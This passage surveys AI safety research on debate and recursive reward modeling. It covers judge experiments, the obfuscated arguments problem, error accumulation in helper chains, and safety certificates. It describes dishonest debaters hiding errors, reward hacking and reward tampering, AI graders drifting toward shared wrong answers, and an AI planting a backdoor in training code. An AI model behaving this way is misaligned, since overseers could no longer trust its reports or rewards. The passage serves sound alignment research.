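| 4 | Honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

### How much the debate helped

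OpenAI presented the main result as an improvement from 59.4% to 88.9%, but these numbers come from different tasks. The judge working alone has to pick one of ten digits, while under precommitment it only has to compare two. Without precommitment, the judge answers the same ten-way question as it does alone, and only the choice of pixels differs. In this like-for-like comparison, debate improved accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four.

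That is still a considerable gain, since a liar picked half of the pixels and the judge had never trained on pixels chosen to mislead it. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. They did not report how the judge did with only one debater, so the results do not separate the benefit of opposition from that of having someone pick informative pixels.

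Besides shortening the list of digits, precommitment let the honest player know which digit to rule out in each game and pick pixels accordingly. The honest player still had to be able to beat all nine wrong digits, because the liar could try any of them. Without precommitment, a liar who started by suggesting an 8 could switch to a 3 when the honest player's pixels made an 8 unlikely. This supports the rule that debaters must stick to their answers.

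The table also shows that the honest player benefited from having the last word. With four pixels and no precommitment, the honest player won only 51.0% of the time when moving first, barely above the judge's accuracy with random pixels, and 68.4% when moving second. With precommitment, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

### Lies that end in 8 or 9

The judge's mistakes on random pixels followed no clear pattern. The successful lies in the debates were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

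Irving and colleagues blame the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, so few of a 5's white pixels are evidence against an 8. The best evidence would be a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the honest player could not show one. Ought found a similar difficulty in proving that something is missing when it used film reviews. Judges overlooked gaps in the evidence, and the second expert had no text to quote to point out those gaps.

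The experiment left out much of what makes debate difficult. The players could reveal only true pixels, whereas any statement in a verbal debate may be false. They could also consult the judge thousands of times before each move, so the experiment shows roughly how debate would turn out between very strong players but gives little evidence about whether agents can learn to play well. In addition, the judge was a neural network with no prior opinion about the image.

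### When true facts are enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the digit game into a mathematical model, which they call a feature debate. The world consists of a long list of features, like the pixels of an image, and the answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the features. Each states an answer, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge knows how likely every possible world was at the start, updates correctly on what the debaters reveal and arrives at an estimate. If the estimate is e and the two answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater scores

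|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|,

and the second debater scores the negative of this. Whoever's answer is closer to the judge's estimate therefore wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about single features, because the opponent could point out such a lie and the judge could check it.

They prove that the true answer wins if it depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all the relevant ones alone. An opponent who reveals irrelevant features wastes only their own turns.

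With fewer turns, the winning answer may be far from the truth. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three fair coins show heads. If each debater can reveal only one coin, the judge sees at most two, and the answer still depends on the third. The judge's estimate therefore stays at 50%, and the best answer for both debaters is "50%", although both can see all three coins. With three turns each, either debater can settle the question by revealing all three.

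Recognizing a digit takes more than three pixels, so the result gives no guarantee for the six-pixel game, and some lies unsurprisingly succeeded. The condition is also demanding, since the appeal of debate was that a short exchange could stand in for an enormous number of considerations. That required debaters to make claims about many facts at once, such as how many primes there are in half of a range, which the opponent could then dispute. Players in a feature debate can only show single facts, while human debaters can make broader claims and can also lie.

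### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One debater has to argue for the wrong animal. Both can say whatever they like and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each may reveal one pixel during the debate, and the judge can be sure only of the revealed pixels.

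Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its center is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says that it is a blade of grass and that the photograph shows a dog playing in the grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation for it. Alice then reveals that pixel.

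One pixel each is enough because the threat of revealing a pixel is the main deterrent to false claims. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can infer that Alice is right.

The researchers played the game informally and published no win rates, but they found that the honest player usually won. Lying was extremely difficult among players who knew the game well. Some of this difficulty may come from the liars being human. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player only has to describe the photograph, but the liar has to quickly invent a consistent one, which an AI system might do easily. OpenAI usually limited how fast the judge could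 ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

### Two debates about theoretical computer science

In the cat-or-dog game, the debaters see a photograph that the judge can't. OpenAI's researchers also held a few debates between experts with a non-expert judge, which is closer to the intended use. The experts agreed on the right answer beforehand, and one of them had to argue against it.

The first debate was about whether two complexity classes, P and BPP, are probably equal. BPP extends P to programs that may flip coins and occasionally be wrong. The debaters wrote a transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, so they could show it to other judges who had not seen the debaters' faces. Even the layperson in the room chose the liar. Irving, who had argued for the truth, told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had slightly misunderstood the question at the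 start. Irving did not notice, so nobody corrected it, and his case looked harder to defend than it was.

In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit with N yes-or-no inputs outputs yes for at least one combination of them. The honest debater said the time probably grows exponentially with N. The liar said it grows only as N² and made up an algorithm to prove it. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, but not from a page on the topic itself, and nothing else they said had to be true.

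A quantum computer can be in several states at once. Each state has a number called an amplitude, whose square is the probability of finding the computer in that state. The liar's algorithm starts with all inputs at zero and slowly moves amplitude towards a combination of inputs that makes the circuit output yes. When the honest debater asked for the exact operation, the liar answered that each step takes a small amount of amplitude from one state and adds the same amount to the other.

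That answer was easy for the honest debater to attack. According to the sentence from Wikipedia, the probabilities always add up to 1, but they don't if the amplitudes change in this way. For instance, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 give probabilities of 64% and 36%. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second makes both amplitudes 0.7 and both probabilities 49%, for a total of 98%. The liar replied that a measurement after each step would correct the total. The honest debater answered that the laws of physics also have to hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its 3,000-word limit.

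The first judge and the several people who later read the transcript all identified the liar. Much as the theory predicts, the debate reduced a question about quantum algorithms to a sum that a layperson could check. Irving and Askell present it only as an illustration. The example favors debate because the liar had to name an algorithm, and an algorithm that doesn't exist is likely to contain a mathematical contradiction. Many practical questions can't be tested this way.

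### Judges who believe what they already think

People tend not to have strong opinions about digits or quantum algorithms. On other topics, they can show belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion instead of by its logic. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that human flaws like this were the most important reason for concern about debate.

Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob has to change the judge's mind in one line of argument, and he may need premises that he and Alice accept but the judge does not. Strong debaters would also learn to influence the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues expected this to help if a bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen, and to do harm otherwise.

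They list several possible remedies, for which the evidence from psychology is mixed:

- Researchers could look for people who are less biased. Earlier studies could partly predict belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- The wording of the instructions matters. People can score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them to what is known and away from what they personally believe.
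- Judges could have more time. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but a third did not.
- Several judges could vote.

A majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If 101 judges vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

Irving and Askell thought that debate as a whole might behave similarly. Debaters would help a biased judge reach better verdicts if the judge was willing to adjust once someone pointed out the bias. A judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it, and would reach worse verdicts than without a debate. There may therefore be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. They did not know which side of the threshold most people are on, and they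 warned that it might differ between questions.

They suggested testing this with résumés. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and found that otherwise identical ones got significantly more calls with white-sounding names than with African American-sounding names. An experimenter could have debaters argue about such applicants. Nobody needs to know whether an applicant deserves the job, because the verdict should not depend on the name. Debate fails the test if a debater can win by subtly exploiting the name.

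### A call for social scientists

Irving and Askell wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* because questions like these concern people, and most safety researchers had experience only with machine learning. They proposed studying debate using only people until AI systems could argue in ordinary language. In an announcement with the same title, they said OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists to work on it full time.

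Irving and Askell drew on research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, year after year, and that short training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. It would matter a great deal whether good judgment carries over from one subject to another, because people would eventually have to judge debates on questions nobody knows the answer to.

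Such experiments are difficult to design. The experimenters have to know the right answer, but the judge must not be able to guess it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The full argument for the right answer must be too long to fit into the debate, or one debater could write it out. The debaters must also be good liars, and experts in a subject often have little practice at lying about it. An honest debater who beats a clumsy liar might still lose to a skilled one, so the experimenters would have to train the debaters before they could learn anything about the judges.

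Irving and Askell estimated that training a very capable AI system this way might eventually take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. They thought even a negative result would be valuable, since it would leave time to try other methods or to slow down dangerous development.

### Physics questions at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 on experiments of this kind. According to *Writeup*, published in early 2020 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the team wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target high because judges should hardly ever go wrong if honesty has a systematic advantage, and because a high target would let them notice failures without running hundreds of debates.

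Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require little mathematics but a good understanding of the concepts. One of them concerns an ice cube with a large air bubble in it that floats in a glass of water: does the water level go down, stay the same or rise when the ice melts? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water.)

At first the debaters exchanged free text, and the researchers recruited judges through an online marketplace, but these judges hurried through the task. The debates still did not work reliably when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with new ones. Both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points instead of narrowing down their disagreement.

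The researchers then structured the debates. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, the opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with just one disputed objection. The last and narrowest round decided the whole debate. This structure made evasion harder but revealed a problem with ambiguous words.

One debate was about an iceberg floating in a tub as air escapes from a large bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the tub overflows. This argument used "the iceberg" ambiguously, to mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, which they don't. The dishonest debater could answer an attack on either step by choosing the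 meaning that made that step true. The honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick to someone who knew little physics.

Irving and colleagues were more hopeful about this in 2018. They imagined a judge who knows no advanced mathematics but can check that a conclusion follows from three premises without understanding their terms. This works only if every term keeps the same meaning throughout, and in the physics debates ordinary words such as "iceberg" changed meaning.

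Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If the copies consistently say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the claim that the tub overflows. If they contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so in the human version a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate answers instead, or the debaters replay the debate from that point.

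The researchers also changed the rules to address other weaknesses. For example, suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Later versions instead scored the debaters on their probabilities. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater scores about 0.02 points lower than the dishonest one when the event happens but about 5.3 points higher when it doesn't, which gives the honest debater a higher average score.

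Neither this report nor the next one gives an overall success rate, so it is hard to tell how close the debates came to the 90% target. The team fixed most of the weaknesses it found but had no remedy for one of them.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

For example, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed the distances had to be equal without friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

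In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which one is false. Both know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes, which nobody has found. The honest debater says that the number is not prime, because a certain test shows this, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it is prime and gives a two-step argument:

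1. The number has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. Apart from itself, it has no prime factor larger than X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that both steps look equally doubtful, and could also split each step into many smaller ranges. At least one step must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof must contain an error that is hard to locate. If the judge checks a few steps on each side, all of them will almost certainly be correct.

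Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so a failure to find the factors means little, while an error in a short proof should be easy to find. But they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and there the honest and dishonest versions looked much the same.

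There is a general recipe for doing so. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks another statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that A is true and that F follows if A is true. If A is false, her first assertion is wrong. If A is true, her second is wrong, since F is false. So exactly one assertion is wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can divide each assertion again in the same way, which gives four assertions, one of them wrong. After 20 rounds there are about a million, still with only one error. An honest opponent who has to guess which half to dispute at each stage will almost never find it.

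The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and others had already pointed out that real debaters might be too weak to find an error. The discovery was that people could deliberately create this situation in ordinary debates about questions that were not especially hard.

Asking the debaters to write out their arguments in full would help with short arguments, but if they can write out and check every step, there is little need for a debate. Banning long and complicated arguments would exclude honest ones too. One honest argument about a physics problem had about 30 parts when it was less than half finished. At the ends of its branches, the two sides often disagreed by only a few percentage points, and the judge would have had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to decide for the honest side.

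According to Barnes and Christiano, the underlying difficulty is that experts often know things for reasons they cannot spell out. An experienced physicist may see at once that an approach to a problem is wrong, but needs an argument made of simple steps to convince a layperson. That argument may be far longer than the thought behind it and give no hint of where an error would be. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the same point about AI systems. A system's own reasoning may be short, while the version people could check is too long for the system to write down.

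Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can probably check arguments too large for a person to follow, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation available for training, or still hold when they contain a few errors. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer correctly, and this will not be apparent from the final answer.

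### The reply from prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, to address this problem. Bob only has to estimate how likely each step in Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the false step as in the older games. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which have to be true, and one is false, though neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps were independent, the whole argument would have only a 37% chance of being sound, so his estimates undermine her conclusion. To defend it, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. She can pick a step at random and say that 99% is too low, but 99 of the 100 steps are true, so on average the estimate is right. If the stakes match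 the odds, she gains one point when the step she picks is true and loses 99 when it is false, so she breaks even over many debates. A debater who hides an error now needs to know where it is, while the opponent doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as the opponent uses, if the honest argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. The example shows why stability is needed. If all 100 of Alice's steps are true and Bob still puts each at 99%, his estimates again undermine her conclusion, this time wrongly. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, too little for her to demonstrate at any single step.

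The protocol therefore protects judges from obfuscated arguments but also rejects some correct ones. How many it rejects depends on how often people and AI systems can find stable arguments for what they know. The physics debates are not encouraging, because the honest arguments in them also depended on differences of a few percentage points.

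## Recursive reward modeling: how the scheme works

Amplification and debate train systems to answer questions. The DeepMind researchers wanted to train agents that act, because they expected people to build such agents anyway. Jan Leike, who led DeepMind's agent alignment team, explains this aim in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Much of what people do at a computer is a sequence of decisions. Someone who looks something up and writes an email decides which websites to open, which links to click and which characters to type. An agent could learn to do this by reinforcement learning if someone could supply the reward. In recursive reward modeling, the reward comes from a person who judges the results with help from agents trained earlier on easier tasks.

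### One agent and one user

Leike and colleagues set out to solve the "agent alignment problem" of how to build agents that do what their users intend. At each step, an agent observes something about its environment and takes an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The user can also communicate with the agent, for example by giving it demonstrations, scores or comparisons. A policy solves the problem if it produces the behavior the user intended. This depends on the user as well as the environment, since two users may want different things in the same situation.

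The problem concerns a single agent and a single user. Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They thought their method would work with any ethical view or legal system, as long as someone could provide enough feedback.

Leike and colleagues hoped that the right reward would prevent a whole class of failures at once, such as an agent resisting being switched off, cheating when nobody is watching, damaging things unrelated to its task, or creating other agents that nobody controls. They give a short argument that a suitable reward must exist. If there are possible courses of events in which the agent avoids all these failures, a reward function could give the agent a reward every few steps, but only while events so far belong to that set. Any optimal agent would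 then avoid the failures. The argument is sound but not very reassuring, because it doesn't help anyone find this reward function or train a model to learn it.

### Easier to judge than to do

The scheme rests on two assumptions:

1. AI systems can learn what a user intends accurately enough.
2. For many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

Leike and colleagues support the first assumption by pointing out that most people learn to understand what others want. With enough labeled examples, machine learning had also done well with concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

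The second assumption allows people to train agents for tasks they could not do themselves. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because someone given only a "yes" usually has to work out the answer to check it. Leike and colleagues thought that asking for an explanation would solve this, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. OpenAI's later debates about physics showed that this can fail, since Barnes could write explanations in which nobody could find the error.

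Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he defended the second assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it. When two committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree more than 60% of the time.

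Judging work is easiest when its faults are visible. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly check whether it works. But a working website may still have a security hole. Leike acknowledged that judging is much harder when somebody has hidden a flaw on purpose. A malicious AI system that writes training code could plant a backdoor in the resulting model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If the code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

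### A chain of helpers

People cannot directly judge some results at all. The material may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network. The effects may also come too late, as when somebody introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. For such tasks, the scheme builds up to the final agent in steps:

1. The user trains an agent, A₁, by judging its results directly, as in the 2017 experiment.
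2. The user trains a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, and A₁ helps the user judge A₂'s results. A reward model learns from these judgments and provides the reward for A₂.
3. A₂ helps the user judge a third agent, A₃, and so on.

A₁ learns to help people judge A₂ rather than to do a simpler version of A₂'s job. It might summarize a large amount of data, find relevant information or solve a small problem that the user has split off. At each step, the user relies on the helpers for more of the work and makes more general judgments. For the scheme to scale, each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge.

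In practice, Leike and colleagues thought it might be better to train all the agents together, so that each helper trains on the kind of work it will have to judge. The agents could be copies of one model.

Leike described to the Future of Life Institute how he would train an agent to design computer chips. The design would be too complicated for even an expert to understand fully, but people can say what they want from a chip, such as a certain number of calculations per second and good thermal properties. He would assign a helper to each of these. One might write a report on how hot the chip gets, and another might estimate its speed. If he couldn't judge the heat report either, he would split up that judgment in the same way until he reached tasks he could judge without help. He would train the helpers for those tasks first and work back up to the chip designer.

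The chip designer would produce far more designs than people could evaluate this way, so a single reward model would learn to predict the verdict that the people and helpers would reach together, and the designer would train on its predictions. In the Future of Life Institute interview in December 2019, a year after the paper, Leike said the recursive part was still only an idea.

### A fantasy novel and a research paper

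The main example from Leike and colleagues is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging its work is slow because somebody has to read each novel. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours. The simulated robots of 2017 needed 700 comparisons between pairs of short clips. The same number of comparisons between novels would require reading up to 1,400 books, which would take more than 9,000 hours.

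A helper could shorten this work in several ways:

- It could summarize the plot.
- It could summarize how the characters develop.
- It could check spelling and grammar.
- It could assess how well the prose flows.

Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel because it deals with only one aspect of the book and requires much less text, and most educated people could do it. The user reads the helper's reports, perhaps along with a few pages of the novel, and judges how good the novel is. A reward model learns from these judgments.

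The helper also learns by reward modeling, so somebody has to judge its reports. Spelling reports are easy to judge because a person can check one page at a time. A plot summary is harder, since a person who has not read the novel can't tell whether the summary left out an important event. The user could split this judgment too, for example by checking each chapter's summary against the chapter and then checking the overall summary against the chapter summaries.

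Leike and colleagues also suggest giving feedback at different levels of detail. Feedback on single paragraphs can cover spelling, fluency and tone, but feedback on plot and character development requires longer passages. It is unclear whether a person can judge if a novel is good from reports on its separate aspects, since a dull book can have an exciting plot summary.

Their other example is an agent that carries out experiments and writes a research paper about them. A helper reviews the paper, checking whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper is clear, new, interesting and true to the results. Leike's slides *Scalable agent alignment* (2019) present this as a checklist that also includes whether any proofs are correct. The user approves the paper if the helpers report that it passes every item that applies.

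### Why the checklist has to be complete

The user has to split the judgment into parts that together cover everything that matters. Suppose the helpers evaluating a chip design report only on speed and heat. The agent designing the chip gets no reward for keeping it affordable, so if an expensive material makes the chip slightly faster, the agent will learn to use it regardless of the price. Training pushes any quality the helpers don't evaluate in an arbitrary direction, usually a bad one.

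Leike and colleagues also hoped to use the scheme to decide how to split a judgment. One agent would propose a split, and another would look for aspects it had missed. Real-world results could also show whether a split was good. Leike considered this a distant prospect when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute. He expected that a human expert would at first write down each split, and he thought three to five levels might be enough for many tasks.

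Recent evidence suggests that AI systems cannot yet write such checklists reliably. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), one language model wrote a list of criteria for a question, and a second used the list to pick the best of several responses. On two standard tests of AI judges, the list often made the second model less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* attributes this partly to criteria written without regard to the responses, and partly to the list format, which cannot express everything that makes one response better than another. However, the judge in these tests could read each response in full. A poor checklist might still be better than none for evaluating a chip design too complex for anyone to understand.

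Some tasks may have no level at which a person can judge with confidence. Leike's example is a book on moral philosophy. Helpers could report whether the book is original, interesting and intuitively plausible. But real progress in moral philosophy might require readers to change their values, and Leike did not know how anyone could judge whether the change was for the better.

### A plan and its largest weakness

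In the comments on *New safety research agenda*, DeepMind's LessWrong post announcing the paper, a reader asked how splitting up a task resembled the logical formulas the paper compared it to. Leike answered that people split up only the evaluation of the result, and the agent does the task without splitting it. He gave an example in which one agent proposes a plan and another names the plan's largest weakness.

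Suppose the plan is to move a hospital's records to a new computer system. The critic points out that doctors will have no access to the records for two days. The user might not have noticed this, but can judge whether it is true and how serious it is. The plan's author wins if the plan passes despite the weakness, and the critic wins if it doesn't.

In logical notation, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Let x be a plan. If the user judges plans without help, the agent is looking for a plan that the user accepts:

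∃x φ(x),

where φ(x) means that plan x passes. With a critic, the user judges a plan x together with a weakness y. The critic names the weakness most likely to sink the plan, so a plan that passes would also have passed with any other weakness. The agent is therefore looking for a plan that survives every criticism:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

If the user also needs help judging the criticism, a third agent can offer a reply z, and the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z). Each further level adds a quantifier, and ∃ and ∀ alternate because agents at neighboring levels have opposite aims.

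Without a critic, the user is like a program that checks solutions to problems in NP. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* refers to an earlier proof that recursive reward modeling can reach PSPACE, as debate can. Irving and colleagues used the same hierarchy of complexity classes for debate.

Leike and colleagues drew two conclusions from the analogy. The first is that many problems should be easier to check than to solve, since most experts believe that P and NP are different. The second is that the scheme should cover a very wide range of tasks, since mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. The first conclusion supports their second assumption less than they suggest. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if some of them are hard to solve, chip designs and novels may not be easy to judge.

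Christiano added in the same discussion that the analogy is loose, because agents do not find the best action at each step. If a critic misses the largest weakness in a bad plan, the plan passes.

### Whether errors grow from agent to agent

None of the helpers will be perfect, because they learn from people, who make mistakes. Leike and colleagues considered it an important open question whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the next.

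A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each round of training introduces wrong verdicts in 1% of cases, and that every percentage point of error in one agent also causes r percentage points of error in the next. The total error after each round is then 1% plus r times the previous error:

| | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors double (r = 2) | 1% | 3% | 7% | 15% | 31% |
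| Errors halve (r = ½) | 1% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

If r is below 1, the total stays under a fixed limit (2% in this example) however long the chain gets. If r is above 1, even a chain of five agents may be too long.

Leike and colleagues suggested reducing errors by having several agents judge the same result, or by training some agents specifically to find and correct the others' mistakes. Combining several judgments tends to average out random mistakes, but not mistakes the agents share.

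Leike and colleagues argue that if people can keep errors within bounds, they can use a proof like mathematical induction to show that every agent in the chain is aligned. They would first need to prove that A₁ is aligned when it trains on direct human judgments. They would then need to prove that if any agent is aligned, the next agent is also aligned when it trains on judgments made with the previous agent's help. Together these two parts would cover a chain of any length. In 2018 nobody had established either part for a realistic task.

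Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team had not done much work on how errors accumulate. Experiments were difficult because a suitable task had to be too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for existing AI systems to do. One could create such a task artificially by having an amateur judge whether a chess position is checkmate, with a helper that colors the squares under attack. Such an experiment would show how well an agent trains on slightly wrong verdicts, but Leike thought there were easier ways to find that out.

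More recent work gives reason to worry about mistakes that agents share. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a system that sets tasks and another that solves them can increasingly agree on wrong answers when they train together. AI graders can also become more lenient, which raises scores without improving ability. *RecurSE* (2026) examined an extreme case in which a model that grades answers trains on grades from a copy of itself. The model's grades and the copy's checks of them are both a yes or no, so training the model to output yes more often also makes the checker more lenient, and the model can raise its reward without reasoning any better. *RecurSE* separates the two kinds of output and stops training before the grades lose their validity. Recursive reward modeling is less exposed to such failures because people judge every helper,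 but helpers copied from one model could still share its blind spots.

### Five challenges

The first part of the induction, that plain reward modeling produces an aligned agent, is already a demanding requirement. Leike and colleagues list five challenges that could prevent it:

1. People may not be able to afford the amount of feedback a complex task requires. Existing material could help. They estimated that annotating every feature-length film in a large online database, about 500,000 hours in total, would cost around $50 million.
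2. A reward model is reliable only in situations similar to those it has feedback on, but it also has to steer the agent through situations the agent has never been in.
3. The agent may find a way to get reward without doing what the user wants, which is known as reward hacking.
4. Some outcomes are unacceptable even once. A cooking robot must not learn about poisonous ingredients by serving them. A large penalty may not be enough to prevent this, because the agent could make up for it with later rewards, so Leike and colleagues suggest blocking such actions altogether.
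5. The agent's behavior may not match its reward, even if the reward is right.

Reward hacking is difficult to prevent because it can look like creativity. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game against Lee Sedol was one that no human player would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. In a boat-racing video game, an agent trained at OpenAI found a small lagoon where targets kept reappearing, and it circled there collecting points instead of finishing the race. Both systems did something people had not thought of, but only AlphaGo's move served the purpose of the game, and a reward model has to recognize that difference.

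Leike and colleagues distinguish between gaming the reward and tampering with it. An agent games the reward when it finds behavior that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. In the Atari game Hero, an agent learned to stand next to a spider, start shooting and turn away, because the reward model gave it credit for a hit that never came. People can correct such mistakes if they keep giving feedback during training. Leike and colleagues also suggest training other agents to search for loopholes, which people can then review and add to the feedback. They still call reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". In the recursive scheme, every helper also trains on a learned reward, so one might learn to write reports that please the user instead of accurate ones. The user would then find it harder to notice loopholes further up the chain.

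An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the system that calculates it. It might alter the feedback, the reward model's code or the computer memory that stores the reward. In the game Super Mario World, players can run their own programs from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this. The remedy includes secure software and hardware, and having the agent plan ahead and evaluate possible futures with its present reward model. Such an agent has no reason to replace the model with one that gives higher rewards, because those extra rewards don't count when it evaluates the future with the present model.

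The fifth challenge, which Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap, is a difference between the reward model and the goal that somebody would infer from the agent's behavior. Suppose a delivery robot has exactly the right reward but finds a tolerable route on its first day and never tries another. An observer would conclude that it values that route for its own sake. Even agents that use their information as well as possible may never find the best behavior if they explore too little. The gap can also arise when rewards come too rarely, training stalls, or conditions change after training. People may therefore have to adjust the reward to compensate for the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering it well away from unsafe situations, and the reward then no longer expresses exactly what they want.

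A more worrying version of the gap is a trained model that pursues a goal that matches the reward during training but not afterwards. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that this was an open question. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* he suggested that people could detect the problem as it happened and retrain the model, as long as they had a reward function they could trust in the new situation. That condition is demanding because reward models are least reliable in new situations.

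### Safety certificates

Even if people overcame all five challenges, they would need evidence that they had. Leike and colleagues proposed that developers produce safety certificates, meaning any evidence that could convince an outsider to trust a system. A certificate might be a score on a secret set of tests held by another organization, evidence about how the system works inside, or a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Developers could use certificates to show that they had acted responsibly and complied with regulations. Certificates might also reduce the pressure to compete, presumably because each developer could see that its rivals were not neglecting safety.

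Reward modeling keeps the goal and the behavior in separate models, so people can test the reward model on judgments it has not seen without understanding the agent. They could also split the agent into one part that writes a readable plan and another that carries it out, so the user can approve the plan first.

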